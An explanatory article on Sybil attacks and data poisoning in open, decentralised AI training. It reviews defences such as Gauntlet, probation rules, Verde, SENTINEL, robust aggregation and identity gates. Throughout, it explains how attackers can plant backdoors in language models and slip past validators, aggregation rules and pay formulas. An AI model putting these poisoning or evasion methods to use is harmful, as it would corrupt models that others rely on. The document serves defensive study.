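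In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), software engineer Russ Cox pieced together the history from public messages. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first small, harmless improvement in October 2021, then contributed useful work. In spring 2022, complaints about slow progress began appearing on the project's mailing list under two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Kumar pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited the time available for the project, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take a larger role.

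By the end of 2022, whoever ran the Jia Tan account could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. In February 2024 they published a version with a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on affected machines over the internet.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it about five weeks later, after noticing that remote logins were taking half a second longer than usual. By then the version had mainly reached test releases and other frequently updated editions of Linux. Developers went back to older versions before it spread to most servers.

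What the Jia Tan account did and what the other accounts wrote are on the public record, but nobody has publicly established who was behind them. Most analysts believe Kumar and Ens were sockpuppets of the same operation, because the names had almost no other presence online and disappeared once Jia Tan had gained influence. This inference is reasonable but not certain, since real users also complain to tired maintainers. Many people suspect a government was involved because the operation took patience and technical skill, but this is also unproven.

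If the inference is right, the operation needed only a handful of identities. Limiting the number of accounts per person would hardly have mattered, since the operation took more than two years and a team could have supplied a real person for every name. The extra accounts worked by making one exhausted volunteer feel that a whole community was waiting. Jia Tan had also earned a good reputation through work that was mostly useful.

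Many projects require a second maintainer to approve each change, so an attacker would have to win trust twice or make a sockpuppet the second maintainer. This works only if reviewers see everything that is released. Part of the xz backdoor appeared only in the package that Jia Tan prepared for download, not in the public code history.

### Fake popularity on code-sharing sites

Most users never read a project's code, so they look for signs that others trust it. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, each account can give a project one star. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, Hao He and colleagues searched records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that did almost nothing except star a project, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time.

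Researchers found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub, with a sharp rise in 2024. Most promoted short-lived projects that spread malware or pirated software, but some promoted AI projects. The stars attracted real attention for less than two months and then became a burden to the project. They are only suspected fakes because the researchers inferred fakery from patterns of activity and couldn't see who paid for the stars.

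Sites that host AI models also display likes and download counts. Download counts are even easier to inflate than stars, because one person can download a file repeatedly without opening new accounts.

### Undoing the damage

Wikipedia can tolerate free accounts largely because editors can undo a sockpuppet's edits. Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of every page, and editors can restore one in seconds. The harm from a false claim depends on how many people read it before an editor removes it. On a page with 200 readers a day, the claim reaches about 200 people if it stays up for a day and 6,000 if it stays up for a month.

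This defence needs a public record of changes, a cheap way to reverse them, and people who can recognise a bad change when they see it. AI projects have some of these:

| Project | Record of who changed what | Reversing a change | Judging a change by reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | public for nearly every edit | takes seconds | usually possible |
| Shared dataset | possible if it stores each item's contributor | easy in the dataset, but not in models already trained on it | possible for one item, impractical for millions |
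| Model repository | public for each new version of a file | easy on the site, but not in copies people have downloaded | not possible from the weights |
| Shared training run | possible if it stores every peer's updates | requires going back to a saved version | not possible from the updates |

Even on Wikipedia, reverting an edit doesn't change copies already made. Someone who knows when a dataset's developers will copy the encyclopedia can insert poisoned text just before, and the copy will keep it even if an editor removes it from Wikipedia minutes later.

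Training runs are the hardest to repair. If one of R peers in a run like Covenant-72B turns out to be malicious, the network can calculate that peer's direct contribution to a round's averaged step (αΔᵣ/R in the earlier notation) and add it back. But the honest peers started every later round from parameters the attacker had altered, so their updates carry some of the attack's effects.

The reliable remedy is to return to a version saved before the attack. If the attack began in round 1,000 and someone notices in round 1,500, everyone loses 500 rounds of work. With 20 peers, a single attacker would have wasted 500 rounds of computing by each of the 19 honest peers, or 9,500 in total. Saving more often doesn't reduce that loss, because it depends on how soon somebody notices the attack. No volunteer can notice it by reading billions of numbers.

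## Making every identity in a training run do its own work

A computer can test whether an update is good by applying it to the model and measuring the result, whereas nobody can tell by reading the update's numbers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system on Bittensor that uses this idea to pay strangers for training. A later version selected the peers for Covenant-72B. Gauntlet's designers wanted each extra identity to require its own share of work, and the system doesn't try to find out who owns a peer.

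### One round of Gauntlet

A validator scores the peers in each round:

1. Each peer p trains on its own and uploads its pseudo-gradient, Δₚ, to cloud storage that everyone can read. The validator ignores uploads outside a short time window.
2. The validator runs cheap checks on many peers. It confirms that an upload arrived in the right format and that the peer's copy of the model is no more than about three steps out of date.
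3. The validator picks a few peers at random and measures how much each one's update improves the model. It does this once on text it assigned to that peer for the round and once on random text.
4. It updates each peer's long-term score, which determines the peer's pay.
5. All peers average the updates of the top scorers, with equal weight for each, and move to the new parameters.

The measurement in step 3 uses the loss, L, which is a number for how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If θ stands for the current parameters, D for a sample of text and β for a small step size, then

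LossScore(Δₚ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔₚ, D)

This is the loss before applying the update minus the loss after it, so a positive score means that the update helped.

Comparing the two samples exposes copied work. A peer that trained on its assigned text should improve the model more on that text than on random text. The validator keeps a running average, μₚ, of how often this happens:

μₚ ← γμₚ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text)

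The sign is +1 if the loss fell more on the assigned text and −1 if it fell more on the random text, and γ sets how slowly the average changes. Suppose Ann's update lowers the loss by 0.012 on her assigned text and by 0.010 on random text. Mallory copies it and uploads it under another name. Ann never trained on Mallory's assigned text, so the copy lowers the loss by about 0.010 on both samples. The sign is then positive about half the time, and Mallory's μ stays near zero. If Mallory instead trains once, on one peer's text, and uploads the result under ten names, nine of the ten fail for the same reason.

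Loss scores vary a lot between rounds, even for a peer that keeps doing the same thing, and the validators in Gauntlet's first run could evaluate only five peers per round. Within a single round, though, the order of the scores was a good guide to quality. Gauntlet therefore uses OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. As in chess, a peer's rating rises when it beats others and falls when it loses. The final score is

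PeerScore = μₚ × LossRating

A copied update can receive an excellent rating, but multiplying that rating by a μ near zero reduces it to almost nothing. Each time a peer fails the low-compute checks, its μ also falls by a quarter, so eight failures in a row leave it with a tenth of its original μ.

Lidin and colleagues tested the ratings on three simulated peers. One trained on the standard amount of text, one trained on twice as much, and one used a model three rounds out of date. The ratings soon separated them, which is good evidence that Gauntlet can recognise useful work. But none of the three was a copier, so the case for the copying test is mostly theoretical.

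The test shows whether a peer's update includes training on its assigned text, but not whether the peer trained separately. An attacker with ten peers could pool their assigned texts, train once on the whole pool, and upload a slightly altered version of the result for each peer. Each version would include training on the right text, so each should tend to pass. As the pool grows, the advantage on any one text shrinks and passing becomes less reliable, but the formula counts only which improvement was larger, not by how much. The attacker would still do ten peers' worth of training, but each peer would get credit for all of it.

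### Why Gauntlet squares the scores

Gauntlet converts scores into pay by subtracting the lowest score in the network, raising the result to a power c, and dividing by the total:

payₚ = (PeerScoreₚ − lowest)ᶜ / Σ(PeerScoreₖ − lowest)ᶜ

The designers set c to 2. They wanted someone with ten graphics processors (GPUs) to run one strong peer instead of ten weak ones.

Whether squaring achieves this depends on how quickly a peer's score rises with its hardware. As a simplification, suppose that a peer with n GPUs scores nᵃ and that pay is simply the score to the power c. One peer with all n GPUs then earns nᵃᶜ, while n peers with one GPU each earn 1 apiece, or n in total. Splitting pays when ac is below 1, and combining pays when it is above 1. With ten GPUs, the results are:

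| Exponent a | One peer, c = 1 | One peer, c = 2 | Ten peers, either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 5.6 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

Without squaring, an operator gains by splitting GPUs among several identities whenever extra GPUs bring diminishing returns. With squaring, the operator gains only if a is below 0.5, so that ten GPUs score less than 3.2 times as much as one before squaring. Diminishing returns are likely, because training on n times as much text reduces the random error in an update only by a factor of √n. The simulation showed that a peer with twice the text gets a higher rating, but that result isn't enough to work out a.

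Unlike this simplification, the full rule subtracts the lowest score in the network from each peer's score, which usually hurts small peers. If the lowest score is 0.9 in the example from the last row of the table, one large peer with a score of 2 earns (2 − 0.9)² ≈ 1.2. Ten small peers with a score of 1 each earn 0.01 apiece, or 0.1 altogether, so splitting is no longer profitable.

But an attacker can influence the lowest score. Suppose three peers score 10, 8 and 6. Subtracting 6 and squaring gives 16, 4 and 0, so the middle peer gets 4/20, or 20% of the pay. If its owner registers a fourth peer that deliberately scores 0, the squared values become 100, 64, 36 and 0, and the middle peer gets 64/200, or 32%. Taken literally, the published formula lets the owner of a mediocre peer profit from adding a bad one, as long as registering it costs less than the extra pay.

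Squaring also gives separate owners a reason to combine their hardware, since only proportional pay removes the incentives both to split and to merge. Lidin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a few powerful peers. Their network therefore discourages Sybil identities partly by favoring whoever has the most GPUs.

Influence over the model is allocated differently from pay. In Gauntlet's first run, each of the top 15 peers had a weight of 1/15 in the average, whether it barely qualified or came first by a wide margin. Suppose a run has 20 places, a peer needs eight GPUs to qualify, and one entity owns 80. The entity would have 5% of the average as one peer and 50% as ten qualifying peers. The lower pay from splitting may deter people who want tokens, but someone who wants to steer the model can accept it in exchange for ten times as much influence.

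The choice of top peers also depended on one party. Yuma Consensus combines the validators' scores to set pay, but the validator with the most stake alone chose which updates to average. Lidin and colleagues chose this design for simplicity and suggested that a later version could spread the job among several validators.

### Two open training runs

Gauntlet's first live run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, and peers could change the training software. On three standard tests, the model roughly matched one that the researchers trained conventionally. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and were within half a percentage point of each other on the other two. Its loss also fell faster than the conventional model's in the first half of the run, which suggests that the payments led people to process more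 text or tune their settings.

Covenant-72B was much larger, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text. LLaMA-2-70B did better on HellaSwag, scoring 84.3% to Covenant-72B's 80.6%. These results show that strangers can train a large, working model for pay, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it doesn't put an open network near the best models of 2026.

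The runs provide less evidence about resistance to attack. Benchmarks would show if an attacker had wrecked the model, but not if one had added a backdoor. All of the published results also come from the teams that built the systems.

On average, 24.4 peers were active in each round of Covenant-72B, and 16.9 had their updates included. The gap doesn't measure cheating, because the network combined at most 20 updates per round, which sometimes left out good ones, and it also rejected work that was poor but honest. The peers' assigned texts could also overlap, which makes copied updates harder to tell from original ones.

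Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 unique peer IDs over the whole run. They call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because a Bittensor ID can change hands and they counted each ID only once. But one company can also hold several IDs at once, or leave and return under a new one, so the 70 IDs could belong to far fewer than 70 entities. The count also doesn't show how many entities held the 17 or so places in a typical round.

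The hardware requirement probably did as much as the scoring to keep Sybil identities out. The organizers expected each peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU per hour, one peer would cost $768 a day. Taking ten of the 20 places would cost $7,680 a day, which is far more than a new email address costs but not much for a company or a government. An attacker who did the work well would also earn tokens, which might cover much of the cost. The requirement also excludes nearly everyone who owns an ordinary computer.

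### A later run on home computers

Agora's public run, held after Covenant AI had left Bittensor, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens from May 14 to June 23, 2026. It mostly used consumer GPUs, and the planned minimum for a home connection was 200 megabits per second. Cheaper hardware lets more people take part, but it also makes each identity cheaper for an attacker.

Avraham and colleagues weight each machine's parameters by the number of text samples it has processed since the last average. As with proportional pay, ten machines therefore have the same total weight whether they run under one account or ten. However, each machine reports its own count, so an owner who could alter the software might report samples that were never processed. The main safeguard is the Authorizer's check that a newcomer is running an unmodified program.

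A new machine that arrives with an out-of-date copy of the model has no influence for its first 500 steps. It only receives updates for 400 steps, then trains without contributing for another 100. The delay is meant to let the machine catch up, and nobody uses it as a trial period to judge whether the owner is honest.

Agora also limits which parts of the training outsiders can handle. Pluralis Research, the company behind it, ran the first and last of the seven stages itself, and only its own machines calculated the averages. These measures reduce the damage an outsider can do, but they also make the run depend on one company.

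### Probation for newcomers

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) proposes a trial period in which other peers repeat some of a newcomer's work before its updates count. The trial builds on a method for a fixed list of peers. The training data and random choices are public, so any peer can calculate exactly what another should have produced. Every peer publishes a hash of its update before anyone knows whose work will be checked. The peers then jointly generate a random number that determines who checks whom.

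If a checker reports that a peer's result is wrong, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the accused peer if the report is correct and the checker if it isn't, which discourages false accusations.

In tests with 16 peers, seven of them malicious, the network usually banned all the attackers within 150 steps of an attack starting. With one checker per step, the chance of catching a given attacker in one step is about 3.5%, because the random draw has to pick an honest checker (9 in 16) and that attacker (1 in 16). An attacker could therefore expect to cheat about 28 times before being caught, and the network relied on robust aggregation to limit the damage until then. With two checkers per step, the network recovered from every attack tested, and the checking used an eighth of the group's computing power.

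Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation rule so that new peers can join. A newcomer trains as usual, but the other peers leave its updates out of the average. It becomes trusted once randomly chosen checkers have approved T of its results, and one missing or wrong result gets it banned. The network admits at most one newcomer on probation for every two trusted peers, and the rest wait in a queue.

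This makes it unprofitable to divide one machine between two identities. Suppose that an attacker does the real work for identity A in a fraction p of the steps and for identity B in the rest, and submits random numbers for whichever it neglects. A passes all T checks with probability pᵀ and B with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so the expected number of trusted identities is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

If T is 10 and the attacker divides the work equally, this comes to about 0.002. Supporting one identity honestly yields exactly 1. An attacker with ten machines can still get ten trusted identities, so the rule makes influence roughly proportional to computing power, as Bitcoin does. Here, though, the computing goes toward checking real training.

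Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making the wait long enough for the model to recover from an attack before a banned attacker can return. In their experiments, when almost half the peers were malicious, 10% of the total training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery. When only about a fifth were malicious, 1% was enough. In a run as long as Covenant-72B's, 10% would be about 619 rounds, or nine days. At the rental price assumed above, a newcomer would spend about $7,000 before having any effect on the model.

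A malicious checker can get around the rule by approving its own side's work without repeating it and using the time saved to support another identity. The network is therefore safe only if attackers hold somewhat less than half of the computing power. A banned attacker can also go through probation and attack again, as often as its resources allow. Gorbunov and colleagues proved their guarantees for a fixed list of peers, and they describe the probation rule as a heuristic.

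### Repeating part of the work

Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, also relies on repetition. The trainer saves versions of the model during training and records which data was used between one version and the next. A verifier can then repeat selected steps, rather than the whole run, and check the results against the saved versions.

The cost depends on how many steps the verifier repeats. Repeating a random 5% adds about 5% to the computing bill. At that rate, someone who fakes 50 steps escapes only 8% of the time, but someone who tampers with a single step escapes 95% of the time. Random checks are therefore much better at catching people who avoid work than saboteurs who need only one bad step. Storage adds to the bill, because one saved copy of a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes.

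Bittensor's IOTA project applies random checks to models split into stages. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes validators that follow randomly chosen miners and repeat all their work for a period. Miners don't know when a validator is following them. Each miner earns a fixed amount per completed calculation, so splitting machines among several identities doesn't change the operator's total earnings.

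A validator needs roughly as much computing power as the miner it follows. With five validators and 100 miners, each miner would be watched about 5% of the time. The validator compares results by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Cosine similarity alone can't detect a result that has the right direction but is ten times too large. Quinque and colleagues also point out that miners can't try better training methods, because a validator has to be able to reproduce their work.

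Verde, which Arasu Arun and colleagues presented in 2025, has at least two workers do the same job and uses a referee only if their results differ. The network accepts matching results. To settle a dispute, the referee looks for the first point of disagreement by comparing the workers' records halfway through the job, then halfway through the part where the disagreement must have begun, and so on. For a job of 1,000 steps, about ten comparisons find the disputed step, and the referee has to repeat only a tiny part of the work to see who is right.

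The referee does little computation, but the network has to do the same training twice. The method also needs at least one honest worker per job, because two dishonest workers who agree on a false result never cause a dispute. Sybil identities let one entity act as both workers. If an entity controls 30% of identities and the network picks two at random for each job, both belong to that entity 9% of the time. With three workers, this falls to 2.7%, but the network does the training three times.

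All methods that compare results have to deal with rounding. Different GPUs can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different totals, which is enough to change a hash completely. Verde avoids this by fixing the order of the arithmetic. The alternative is to accept small differences, but then an attacker can hide small changes among them.

### Checking generated text

In some kinds of training, peers contribute text instead of updates. For example, a peer may run a model on many math problems while another computer trains the model on the successful attempts. A peer could save money by generating the answers with a smaller model. TOPLOC, which Jack Min Ong and colleagues published in 2025, checks which model a peer used.

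While generating text, the peer records a short fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A verifier runs the finished text through the model that the peer should have used and compares fingerprints. This is faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once instead of producing them one by one. TOPLOC uses locality-sensitive hashing, in which similar inputs produce similar fingerprints, so small rounding differences don't cause a mismatch.

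A matching fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a peer could produce the text some other way and then run it through the model. So the network also has to check whether the model was likely to choose those words. Even text that the model wrote may be a biased selection, if a peer generates a hundred answers and submits the one it prefers.

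### Looking for unusual results

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) covers models split into stages, as in Agora, and avoids repeating any work. Full duplication would take half of the computing power, and occasional spot checks may come too late because some attacks ruin a model within a few steps.

SENTINEL instead places trusted verifiers between stages. Each verifier keeps a running average of the results that pass through it and flags any machine whose results differ from that average by more than a threshold, which adjusts automatically to keep false alarms rare. SENTINEL bans a machine after five violations, or immediately after an extreme deviation. Machines can clear old violations with 100 clean steps.

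The researchers tested more than 75 attack variations and trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with as many as 176 workers. SENTINEL caught damaging attacks more reliably than weak ones. That is the better pattern if the aim is to keep training on course, but these attacks were meant to disrupt training, and a backdoor can be harmful without raising the loss.

SENTINEL also assumes that attackers control less than half of the machines in every stage, so something else has to limit Sybil identities. Keeping attackers below half of the whole network may not keep them below half of every stage. Suppose strangers can join five stages of ten machines each, and one attacker owns 30% of all machines. If the network assigns machines at random, the attacker has a 15% chance of controlling at least half of any given stage, and about a 56% chance of controlling at least half of one or more of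 the five. Larger stages reduce this risk.

### Puzzles that get easier

A network can also require identities to solve puzzles that have nothing to do with training, but a single puzzle on joining is a weak barrier. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* compared its own method with one in which each new identity takes five seconds of computing. At that rate, someone with 100 processors could create 72,000 identities an hour.

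*Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie) proposes SyDeLP, which requires every identity to solve a new puzzle in every round. The puzzle is a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must be done in order, so extra processors can't speed it up. Each puzzle includes the identity's public key and a value from the latest block on a blockchain, which prevents an attacker from reusing a solution or preparing one in advance.

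Honest participants would find this tiresome, so the puzzles get easier with good conduct. After each round, an averaging rule decides which updates look trustworthy. Each accepted update raises its sender's score Φ by 1, and each rejected one lowers it by 1. If the run lasts T rounds and the first puzzle takes D steps, a participant's next puzzle takes

D × ((T − α)/(T − 1))^Φ

steps, where α is a setting that controls the discount. With T = 100 and α = 2, the puzzle shrinks by about 1% for each accepted update, to 60% of its original length after 50 and 37% after 99.

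The discount also helps attackers who behave well at first, because they can use the time saved to support more identities. Mosqueda González and colleagues chose the formula to limit this. An attacker who can solve P full-length puzzles per round can have at most αP identities by the end of the run. With α = 2, an attacker who can support 20 identities at the start can support at most 40 later. A larger α gives honest participants a bigger discount but raises this limit in proportion.

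The proof assumes the network knows how much computing power an attacker has. It also limits the attacker only in proportion to that power, and solving the puzzles does not help train the model.

The experiments tested less than the proof covers. They used 100 participants, 33 of them malicious, and a small model that recognises spam text messages. SyDeLP withstood more attacks than two rival methods, including SybilWall. But the number of attackers was fixed, so the results reflect the averaging rule and provide little evidence about whether the puzzles would have kept Sybil identities out. The researchers left the attack described in the proof for later work. No method stopped attackers who swapped the labels "spam" and "not spam" and trained a different model for each Sybil, which made the spam filter almost useless.

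### Honest work with a harmful purpose

An attacker who does all the required work can still poison the model. Gauntlet is especially exposed because it lets peers train however they like. An attacker can train properly on the assigned text and add examples in which a rare phrase triggers a harmful answer. The update still improves the model on ordinary text, which is what the validator measures. If the phrase occurs in one document in a million, only about one in 1,000 random samples of 1,000 documents will include it.

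Exact repetition gives stronger protection. If the network fixes the data, the starting point and the random choices, there is only one correct update, and a checker who repeats the step will notice if a peer has poisoned it. The drawback is that nobody can improve on the prescribed method, and Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet partly to encourage such improvements. An attacker may instead poison the training data, which the check would miss because an honest peer that trains on poisoned text produces exactly the update the checker expects.

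An attacker can also work honestly until it has a good rating and then send harmful updates. Gauntlet scales updates so that no peer can dominate the average by sending larger numbers, but an attacker with enough hardware can still gain influence by running more peers.

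## Combining training updates when one actor may send many

An attacker who runs several peers can send several updates per round, and the rule for combining updates determines how far the attacker can move the model. A plain average offers no protection. Robust aggregation replaces it with a calculation that limits the effect of a minority of bad updates.

### Mean, median and Krum

Suppose five honest peers propose changing one parameter of a model by 8, 10, 11, 12 and 15 (in some tiny unit), and every Sybil identity proposes 100. A network could combine the proposals in several ways:

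- The mean adds them up and divides by their number.
- The median takes the middle value. In a real model, the software does this separately for every parameter.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest few values and averages the rest.
- Krum, which Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, adopts one peer's entire update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers it should withstand. The lowest score wins.

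With two Sybils, n is 7 and f is 2, so Krum scores each update on its three nearest neighbours. The update of 10 has neighbours at 11, 12 and 8 and scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, the lowest score. Each Sybil's nearest neighbours are the other Sybil, at distance 0, and the honest updates of 15 and 12, so it scores 85² + 88² = 14,969.

| Rule | 2 Sybils | 5 Sybils | 6 Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 36.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
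| Median | 12 | 57.5 | 100 |
| Krum | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Krum requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so it can't be set to withstand five attackers out of ten. At the highest permitted f, it compares each update with its five nearest neighbours. If five Sybils send identical updates, each has four identical neighbours and one distant one, which gives it a slightly better score than any honest peer. With six Sybils, each has five identical neighbours and scores zero, the best possible score.

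No formula can reliably identify malicious peers from their updates alone. If six peers send 100 and five send values between 8 and 15, the six could be Sybils, or they could be honest and the other five malicious. The formula has to give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Attackers also have some influence while they are a minority. In the example, two Sybils raise the median from 11 to 12. That is still within the honest range, but small shifts in the same direction can add up over thousands of rounds. In *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe attacks tailored to Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. Some of these attacks avoid rejection by keeping malicious updates close to honest ones.

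Robust rules also discard honest work. If the peer that proposed 15 is the only hospital treating a rare disease, the median barely reflects what it learned. Krum uses one update and discards the rest, so in a run with 20 peers it would waste 95% of each round's computing, a serious loss for a network meant to pool computing power.

Information from outside the list of updates can help. FLTrust, a method from 2021, scores updates against a small clean dataset on a central server. It can withstand a malicious majority, but everybody has to trust whoever runs the server and chose the data.

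*OpenCLAW-Nexus* multiplies each node's weight in the average by its reputation, which is based on its track record. Other nodes test each update on public images, and a node that fails ten times in a row drops from the starting reputation of 0.5 to about 0.06. With a fifth of the nodes malicious, the resulting model classified 72.6% of test images correctly, within half a percentage point of FLTrust's accuracy.

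However, a peer with a ruined reputation can return under a new name with a reputation of 0.5. New identities must wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate the averaging or join important votes, but the published rule doesn't stop them from submitting updates while they wait. As with Gauntlet, an update that carries a backdoor can pass the tests.

### Discounting updates that resemble one another

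SybilWall builds on FoolsGold, a method that Clement Fung and colleagues published in 2020. FoolsGold gives little weight to peers whose accumulated updates are too similar. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 if two peers' totals point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

This can work even against a Sybil majority, unless the attacker makes the copies differ. Suppose each Sybil sends a shared update v plus its own random noise ε. The noise in two such updates is unrelated, so only v contributes to their similarity, but both parts contribute to their length. The expected similarity is therefore about

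|v|² / (|v|² + |ε|²)

which falls from 1 to 0.5 when the noise is as large as v. Honest peers, meanwhile, may look alike because they train the same model on similar data. If their similarity is above 0.5, FoolsGold penalises them instead of the Sybils.

### An experiment with hospital records

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* tested these rules on 546,028 hospital admissions. Ten simulated hospitals held uneven shares of the records and jointly trained a small neural network to predict which patients died in hospital. Between 2 and 15 Sybils joined in round 10 of 50, making up 17% to 60% of participants. In some tests they all sent the same random update, and in others each added its own noise. Other Sybils trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, so that deaths counted as survivals.

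The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. A perfect model scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and plain averaging without an attack scored 0.874. The table gives the results with ten hospitals and ten Sybils.

| Defence | Identical updates | Updates with separate noise | Reversed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
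| Median | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | failed | 0.892 |
| Identity check | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

The median and Krum worked while Sybils were a minority. However, the researchers configured the rules with the number of Sybils, as far as each rule's limits allowed, and a real network would not have that information.

FoolsGold held the AUC at 0.888 against identical updates even when Sybils made up 60% of participants. When each Sybil added its own noise, five were enough to defeat it. The hospitals' updates then resembled one another more than the Sybils' updates did, so FoolsGold gradually took weight away from the hospitals. By round 26 the Sybils had all the weight, and the AUC ended at 0.464.

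Smaller amounts of noise defeated the median but not Krum or FoolsGold, and no single amount defeated every rule. An attacker who knows which rule a network uses can therefore choose an attack to suit it, so keeping several rules in reserve may help only if the attacker can't tell which one is active.

The identity check, or gate, avoids the problem by restricting who may send updates. An authority such as a licensing board gives each hospital a credential, and a blockchain registry accepts submissions only from credential holders. The gate rejected all 15,785 Sybil submissions during training, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack. That performance was close to guaranteed because rejected updates can't affect the average, so the tests mainly show that the software enforced the rule.

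The gate doesn't stop a hospital with a valid credential from poisoning its own updates. The average AUC over three runs fell to 0.746 when the largest hospital reversed its outcomes, and to 0.411 when the two largest did. Combining updates by their median after the gate kept the AUC at about 0.893 in both cases and against 15 outside Sybils.

That strongly supports combining the two defences, at least against crude attacks by one or two insiders out of ten. The experiments didn't cover insiders who collude to plant a backdoor or lie about how much data they have. The records came from a single hospital system, and the model had 4,225 parameters. Covenant-72B has about 17 million times as many.

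It is unclear how an open network could use such an admission check. Licensing boards keep lists of hospitals, but nobody has a comparable list of people with graphics processors. A network of strangers would have to use personhood credentials, stake or proof of training work instead, and each of these lets some attackers acquire several identities.

### Why a few poisoned examples can be enough

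Robust aggregation limits the damage a small share of bad updates can do. Poisoned training data is harder to limit this way, because an attack's success may depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text that were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a particular phrase. One hundred documents didn't work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

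The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when the researchers fine-tuned existing models, a later stage of training that used much less data. Further training on clean text weakened the one backdoor they tested this on. The size of this effect varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The threshold of 250 isn't universal, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) found a higher threshold for a fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter AI agent. In 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded at about 1,000. But here too, adding clean data didn't protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples.

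Later safety training may not remove such a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned at most 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training. The backdoors survived later training on clean data and worked more often in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 4 billion parameters. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

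For a shared dataset, the number of identities an attacker needs depends on how much each may contribute. Suppose a project has collected ten million documents and accepts up to ten from each identity. An attacker who wants to add 250 documents needs 25 identities, or only one if the project sets no limit per identity. Those documents will make up 0.0025% of the dataset. If the project grows to a hundred million documents, 25 identities may still be enough under the same limit.

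Souly and colleagues trained each model with all the data in one place, so their results don't show how many poisoned documents an attacker would need when peers train separately and then combine their updates. If all the poisoned text went to one peer, the median might suppress much of what that peer learned from it. If the text were spread among many peers, their updates might all carry some of its effect, and a robust rule would have no unusual minority to remove.

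### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the successful ones. Each peer can learn from attempts that other peers send.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, examined what happens when some peers send answers that get full marks but contain something harmful. The danger arises because the scoring programs mainly check an answer's format and final result. In most of their tests, one of four peers was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. They tried four attacks on maths or programming tasks and two defences:

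| What the attacker wanted honest models to do | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an irrelevant phrase | nearly 100% of answers | stopped it | stopped it |
| Make a particular arithmetic error | about 90% | did not stop it | slowed it, then reversed it |
| Use the attacker's software library | more than 50% | stopped it | stopped it |
| Write needlessly long answers | length more than doubled | did not stop it | did not stop it |

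The probability check requires all peers to have the same model. Each peer calculates whether its own copy could plausibly have produced every word of an answer, and rejects the answer if not. The arithmetic error got through because these small models sometimes made it on their own. Peers could catch every altered answer by repeating each other's work exactly, but this requires identical models and arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine, as in Verde.

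The judge is a separate, larger model that checks each answer for mistakes or suspicious content. It works even when peers have different models, but it accepted only about 75% of a sample of good, honest answers, so it would waste some useful work. The paper reports that the judge stopped the attack on code, but *Hail to the Thief*, a blog summary from Gensyn, the company behind the research, reports that it was not used successfully for code. The attackers did not try to fool either defence, so these results probably overstate how well the defences would work against someone who knew about them.

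Blagoev and colleagues point out that two malicious peers out of eight have the same effect as one out of four, because only the share of malicious answers matters. If every identity may submit the same number of answers, an attacker can increase that share by creating Sybils.

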